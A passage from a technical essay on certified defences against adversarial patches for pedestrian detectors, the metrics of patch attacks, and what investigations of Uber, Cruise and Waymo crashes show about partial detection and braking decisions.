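With the default settings, ObjectSeeker can't certify any object at a coverage T of 0.6 or more, because the left side of the condition is only 0.6 even if M fits the whole pedestrian exactly. It therefore can't certify Bansal and colleagues' 80% or the containment that Cheng and colleagues require. A designer could raise the limit by discarding a box only if another one covers, say, 90% of it, but more duplicates would then remain and the detector's precision would fall.

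The limit is usually even lower for patches on an object. If a small patch is in the middle of the pedestrian, hiding the patch also hides at least half of the pedestrian, which lowers the limit to about 0.3.

The averages that Xiang and colleagues report for VOC fit this explanation. Over all values of T from 0 to 1, certified recall averaged 34.5% for patches far from the object, 25.7% for patches close to it and 4.35% for patches over it. If certified recall had stayed at its T = 0 level up to the limit of 0.6 and then dropped to zero, the averages would have been 35.3%, 28.0% and 10.8%. So as T rises, certified recall for distant patches barely falls until T reaches the limit, while most of the certified recall for patches over the object is lost well before that.

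Xiang and colleagues consider T = 0 good enough for counting objects or recognising traffic signs, but suggest a larger T for a robot that has to get past many large obstacles without a collision. A self-driving car has to do that too. Their position is more cautious than that of the earlier paper, also by Xiang and Mittal, which called partial detection sufficient for a self-driving car.

### What stricter definitions cost

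Since coverage doesn't penalise oversized boxes, Xiang and colleagues also built a version of ObjectSeeker that certifies IoU. It relies on boxes that are at least 5% of the image's width or height away from the hidden part of the image. Hiding that part hardly changes these boxes, so duplicates are nearly identical and a strict rule can remove them.

This version guarantees an IoU above 0.5 only when the patch is far from the object:

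| Dataset and detector | Any overlap (T = 0) | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOR | 58.9% | 48.3% |
| VOC, Swin | 68.0% | 34.9% |
| COCO, YOLOR | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| COCO, Swin | 34.9% | 28.6% |

The stricter standard lowers YOLOR's certified recall by 4 to 11 percentage points. On VOC, it halves Swin's, so Swin outperforms YOLOR only under the lenient standard. Because coverage is never lower than IoU, boxes that meet the stricter standard also cover more than half of the object, but they need not contain all of it.

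Xiang and colleagues say the ultimate goal is a defence that always outputs boxes and guarantees their IoU. They say this is significantly harder when the patch is close to the object or over it, and they report no certified IoU for those positions.

The guarantees above also assume a single patch. Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker against two patches, each covering 0.5% of the image, on 200 VOC images and a sample of patch positions. Certified recall was 51.7% when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were over it.

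ObjectSeeker is also slow. On one graphics processor, even a reduced version with 10 lines in each direction took 0.77 s per image, and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 11 m in that time. The reduced version's certified recall on VOC for distant patches was 58.4%, almost the same as the full version's. With eight processors and smaller images, it took 0.04 s per image, fast enough for 25 frames a second. So ObjectSeeker could run in real time, but only with much more hardware than an ordinary detector needs.

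### How often attacks hide a person completely

Certificates give a lower limit on what a defence can withstand, whereas attack tests measure how often one particular patch succeeds, usually against an undefended detector. Cao and colleagues ran attack tests with their own patch and with T-SEA, an earlier patch they based their method on. They trained each patch against a single detector, using low-resolution photographs, then tested it on seven sets of driving images.

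They repeated this with patches trained against different detectors. For seven of these detectors, their own patch had an average PASR of 45% to 59% over the driving images, compared with 36% to 51% for T-SEA. PASR counts an image as attacked only if at least one person in it is not touched by any predicted box. Accepting partial boxes as detections makes the attacks look less effective, but these patches still hid somebody completely in about half of the images.

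They also report the usual attack success rate (ASR), the share of people for whom the detector no longer draws a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. One might expect ASR always to be higher, because it counts partial detections as successes for the attacker as well as complete misses. For patches trained against the detector YOLOv3-tiny, that was true of INRIA, a set of everyday photographs of people, but not of BDD100k, which contains driving images:

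| Patch and test images | PASR | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| T-SEA, INRIA | 52.2% | 56.6% |
| Cao and colleagues, INRIA | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| T-SEA, BDD100k | 60.6% | 55.3% |
| Cao and colleagues, BDD100k | 67.3% | 64.6% |

The INRIA figures are for attacks on the detector YOLOv3. PASR can be lower or higher than ASR because PASR counts images and ASR counts people. Suppose a patch makes a detector miss 20% of people completely and draw a poor box around another 15%. ASR is then 35%, however many people each image shows. If every image shows one person, PASR is 20%. If the misses are independent, PASR rises to 36% with two people in each image and 49% with three.

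The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't measure how many people the detector found only partly. In the example with three people in each image, PASR would be 49% even if the detector never drew a partial box. To measure partial detection, Cao and colleagues could count the people whom no box touches and subtract their share from ASR. Their definition of a hidden pedestrian already allows this count, before they combine the results by image.

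PASR may also overstate the risk on a real street, because these tests put a patch on every person the detector had found. If only one of five pedestrians wore a patch, the attack would have one chance to hide someone instead of five.

### What a car should do with an alert

DetectorGuard's alert means that the detector may have missed an object, but it doesn't give the object's class or position. In the published version, the alert also replaces the detector's output, so the planner receives no boxes for any road user in that frame. A designer would presumably keep the detector's boxes and add the alert to them.

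Xiang and colleagues show that, for the coverage guarantee, an alert is equivalent to drawing a box of every class around the entire image. Such boxes would meet even Cheng and colleagues' requirement, but a planner that treated them as real objects would have to stop. Stopping would protect the pedestrian if the car still had room, but DetectorGuard raises false alerts on about 1.5% of KITTI images, so the car would stop too often to make much progress.

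Braking gently while checking again is a better response. Suppose the alert comes when the pedestrian is 30 m away, and the car, travelling at 50 km/h, needs one second of further images to confirm it. These are the results if the car takes 0.5 s to react to the alert and then either keeps its speed or brakes gently for that second:

| Response during the extra second | Result after full braking at 7 m/s² |
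|---|---|
| Keep driving at 50 km/h | Hits him at about 29 km/h |
| Brake at 3 m/s² | Stops about 2 m short of him |

If the alert turns out to be false, the gentle braking will have slowed the car by 11 km/h. That is tolerable occasionally, but not every few seconds. If false alerts were independent and occurred at a rate of 1.5%, braking only after alerts in three consecutive frames would reduce false braking from once every seven seconds to about once every eight hours. False alerts probably come in bunches, so the real improvement would be smaller.

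Waiting for several alerts also creates a gap in the guarantee. DetectorGuard guarantees a partial box or an alert in each frame, but not the same one every time. If boxes and alerts alternate, a car that waits for three alerts in a row will never brake in response to them, and a tracker that needs four boxes in a row will never confirm the pedestrian. To close this gap, the car would have to count both as evidence of the same object.

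To do that, it needs to know where the alert came from. DetectorGuard has this information because it raises an alert when marks cluster at a particular place on its map. If the detector misses a certified object, the proof guarantees that some of the marks correspond to the object's position. A system could pass that position to the planner instead of discarding it.

The marks would show the pedestrian's position only roughly, because each point on the map depends on a square 33 pixels wide in the shrunken image, which covers about 1.6 m at a distance of 30 m with the example camera. They might not show whether the pedestrian is at the edge of the lane or on the pavement. They would also give only a direction, but a lidar could measure the distance to whatever is there. A printed pattern that confuses a camera's detector doesn't normally change those measurements.

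Lidar can also be deceived. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack with a specially shaped object that a lidar-based detector missed 71% of the time. The attackers had complete knowledge of the system. Deceiving both lidar and camera at the same place would be harder than deceiving the camera alone.

Modas and colleagues also describe attacks that make a car detect objects that aren't there, which may cause it to stop suddenly. DetectorGuard's proof doesn't cover these attacks, because it limits how far a patch can lower the scores on the map but not how far it can raise them. A patch might therefore cause an alert on an empty road. The second classifier that Xiang and Mittal propose for checking boxes wouldn't remove false marks from the map. If a car stopped hard at every alert, an attacker could use the defence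 to cause a rear-end collision. Given the alert's position, the car could check that spot with lidar and brake hard only if something is there.

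## What recorded crashes show about partial detection

Most of the evidence so far comes from stored images, test tracks and simulators. Crash investigations show how a car behaves with a real planner, real brakes and other people on the road, which many of those tests lack. None of the investigations described here mentions an adversarial patch.

Crashes are a biased sample, however. A car that stops for an arm showing behind a van leaves no crash report, and a company that publishes such a stop has chosen the example itself. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times before one of them killed a pedestrian there in 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cruise (2024) counted over five million miles of driving before one of its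 cars first injured a pedestrian. Neither figure measures how often the cars braked in time for someone they had only partly detected, so the crashes can show that a premise sometimes fails, but not how often.

### Detected for 5.6 seconds

The pedestrian in Tempe was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car, a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel, was approaching at about 71 km/h (44 mph). Its sensors detected her 5.6 s before the impact and tracked her until the car hit her. These are the main entries in the NTSB's timeline, with distances calculated from the recorded speeds:

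| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 108 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 to 52 m | Vehicle or other, alternating | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
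| 1.5 s | 28 m | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At this speed, a car with the example car's reaction time and braking force needs about 38 m to stop, so Uber's car had room to stop until about two seconds before the impact.

The software predicted an object's movement from its label and its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever the label changed. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and predicted that an object labelled "vehicle" or "bicycle" would follow its lane. So although it detected the woman repeatedly, it never predicted that she would walk across the road.

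The label therefore mattered much more than Xiang and Mittal's argument suggests. Their example of a car mistaken for a pedestrian works only if the software already places the object in the car's path. Bansal and colleagues' condition is that the software must assume the worst about an object's movement. This fits the crash better, and Uber's software didn't meet it.

Of the six premises behind the safety claim, the one about timing held in the Uber crash, and the NTSB doesn't report an error in the woman's measured position. The system also kept detecting her, but it discarded her motion history when it changed her label. The premise about persistence should therefore require the tracker to keep an object's history when its label changes. Uber changed its tracker to do this after the crash.

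The premise that the planner will brake did not hold in this crash. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 s before the impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed it to do this whenever avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over, but the software did not warn her. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision entirely. It calculated that hard braking would not, so it sounded an alarm and started to slow the car gently. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

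If the car had braked within Uber's limits from the moment the software recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian at about 56 km/h, because those limits made the braking force build up slowly. Police estimated that the car could decelerate at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard after a delay of 0.2 s, it would have hit her at about 23 km/h.

Uber suppressed braking because it was concerned about false alarms. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the Uber car from behind. These collisions show why a designer might worry about stopping suddenly, although the figures don't show how many followed needless braking, since cars also get hit from behind while waiting in traffic.

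Volvo's emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's software drove the car. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction. The system braked 1.4 s before the original impact and avoided her in 17 of the variations. The car didn't have to stop before reaching her, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three variations, it hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h). The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the outcome, but the results support the idea that even late braking is worthwhile.

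Fortune (2019) reports a similar claim from Uber, which told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Braking at only about 3 m/s² from that point would have stopped the car in time. But Uber had revised the software in response to this crash, so the claim doesn't show how well the new version would handle a situation its designers hadn't seen.

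In the forward camera's video, the woman was only partly visible at first. Her shoes appeared about two seconds before the impact, followed by the wheel rims of her bicycle. The car was about 38 m away when the shoes appeared, so if it had relied on that camera alone, it would have had to brake for them immediately. Lidar and radar had already been detecting her for more than three seconds by then.

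The software was only part of the cause. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor safety management, among other factors.

A more recent case shows that a label can matter even after a car has stopped. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and two extended stop arms. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's preliminary findings. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus illegally. No one was hurt. The car had to identify the school bus and interpret its signals correctly, so a better box around the bus wouldn't have helped.

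### A bus predicted from its hidden half

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco relied on old information for too long, whereas the software in Tempe had discarded useful past information. A two-section articulated bus pulled out of a stop in front of the Cruise car. The car had detected both sections, but then the rear one completely blocked its view of the front one.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software assumed that the bus's hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear section would follow it, but the bus was slowing down. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, according to a statement by Cruise's chief executive quoted in Claims Journal's *GM Recalls 300 Self-Driving Vehicles to Update Software After Crash* (2023). If the bus had stopped and the car was braking at 7 m/s², the car would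 have needed about 1.4 m more to avoid the collision.

The car's sensors detected the part of the bus that it was about to hit. Cruise reports no failure to detect the rear section and no error in measuring its distance. But the planner did not brake in time for what the sensors detected. If the software had based its prediction on the rear section alone, it might have detected that the bus was slowing down.

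This supports the view that the nearest surface matters most. It also shows a risk in inferring the whole of a partly hidden object, as systems do when they draw full-body boxes around pedestrians. The inferred part can help estimate how much room the object takes up, but it shouldn't override the measured movement of the visible part. The same applies to the predictions a tracker uses to fill in missed frames, which become dangerous if the object has stopped.

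Cruise said that it corrected the software two days after the collision and that the problem had caused no other crashes. The recall covered 300 vehicles.

Another incident may have involved the opposite problem, a failure to account for an object's full extent. Before the Tempe crash, one of Uber's test cars hit a bent bicycle-lane bollard that stuck out into the car's lane. This is the kind of collision Cheng and colleagues want to prevent. The NTSB mentions the incident only briefly and doesn't say what the car had detected, so a box that covered only part of the bollard is just one possible explanation.

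### A leg beside the car

The clearest recorded example of partial detection comes from a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then drove on, dragging her about 6 m. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis.

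Cruise's software detected, labelled and tracked the woman for about 35 s before the Nissan hit her. Within a second of that collision, it was labelling and tracking her only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 s before the car hit her, and the software last labelled her correctly 0.3 s before that second impact. It then detected an unknown object and "occupied space" ahead of the car. The car started braking 0.25 s before the impact but slowed only from 31 to 30 km/h.

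The car therefore braked for something it couldn't identify, as Xiang and Mittal's view requires, but it didn't have enough time to avoid her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 s before the impact, when she was 6.55 m away. With the example's reaction time and braking force, a car that began to react when she landed would have hit her at about 21 km/h.

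But the car could have responded to the first collision. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was travelling at 28 km/h and was about 23 m from where it would hit her. The example car can stop from that speed in a little over 8 m. Exponent concluded that the crash might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Cruise went further in its own summary, stating that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent does list the failure to anticipate that she might enter the lane as a contributing factor.

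The car's response to the impact depended on where the software placed the woman. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had correctly identified a frontal collision. For a side collision like the one it registered, it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for this decision could detect only her leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. Because the software had no consistent detections of her, it placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it.

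After an initial stop of less than 0.1 s, the car began to pull over, reaching 12 km/h with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from treating that lane as a place to stop.

A wide-angle camera on the car's left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them. The car stopped 8.8 s after the impact, and only because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

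A correctly labeled box around those legs would have met the most lenient coverage criterion. But that would not have been enough for the car to act safely unless the software also inferred that the rest of her was under the car. The premises about position and persistence did not hold, and neither did the assumption that stopping is enough, because the car also had to stay stopped.

Cruise's software would have made the same choice between stopping and pulling over even if it had labelled the pedestrian correctly, because after a collision it treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

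Requiring the detection box to contain every visible part of the woman wouldn't have solved the problem either, since most of her was hidden. The software could instead have kept a record that it had been tracking a person nearby and treated her disappearance as a reason not to move. Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably also have hit her, but that an attentive one would have checked what had happened before driving on.

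Cruise later acknowledged in a recall filing that its cars could respond wrongly after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of them. NHTSA reported that the recall covered 950 vehicles.

Exponent relied on data from Cruise and couldn't guarantee that the data were complete or accurate. Redactions in the published report remove much of the description of what the sensors and software detected. In an independent analysis, Koopman (2024) notes that Exponent and the law firm that investigated Cruise's dealings with regulators both left safety engineering outside their scope. He argues that their reports still contain enough information to reconstruct the events and draw further safety lessons.

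### A child behind a stopped vehicle

A crash near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 further supports Xiang and Mittal's view. A driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had come out from behind a stopped vehicle. In a statement quoted by *Waymo Driverless Vehicle Hits Child in California*, the company said its car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked hard. It said the car slowed from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to less than 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her.

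The accounts differ on where the girl came from. When NHTSA opened its investigation, it described a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB's preliminary findings, as Land Line reports them, describe a queue of five vehicles at an intersection with stop signs. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and hurried across the road between it and the one ahead. The car hit her near its right headlight.

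Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that police first said the child had no reported injuries, but Waymo later told NHTSA that she had minor injuries. The NTSB also lists minor injuries and says she didn't need medical transport.

If Waymo's account is right, the car detected a visible part of the girl, located it accurately enough and braked immediately, and failed only because it didn't have enough room left to stop. Waymo doesn't describe the bounding box, so we don't know how much of her the car had detected when it began to brake.

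The reported speeds give a rough idea of how much an early response helped. With the example's reaction time and braking force, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph travels about 7.4 m from first detection to impact. If the car had responded 0.2 s later to get a more complete view of her, it would have hit her at about 12 mph, and a delay of 0.5 s to confirm her over five frames would have left it no time to slow from 17 mph.

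Waymo also says that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The Robot Report notes that this is hard to verify because Waymo hasn't released a video. Under the assumptions used here, a driver who hit her at 14 mph would have started braking about 0.8 s after she appeared. That would be quick, since Exponent cites 1.1 to 1.6 s as typical even for hazards that drivers expect. On reaction time alone, then, Waymo's comparison doesn't seem unfair to humans.

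But a careful human might have been driving more slowly. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that the crash happened in a school zone at about 8:30 a.m., and that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck* reports that NHTSA is examining how the software responds to such cues and whether it was cautious enough. The NTSB's investigation was still open when the agency published its preliminary findings in March 2026.

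On the same assumptions, the car would have stopped just short of the girl if it had been travelling at 16 mph instead of 17.
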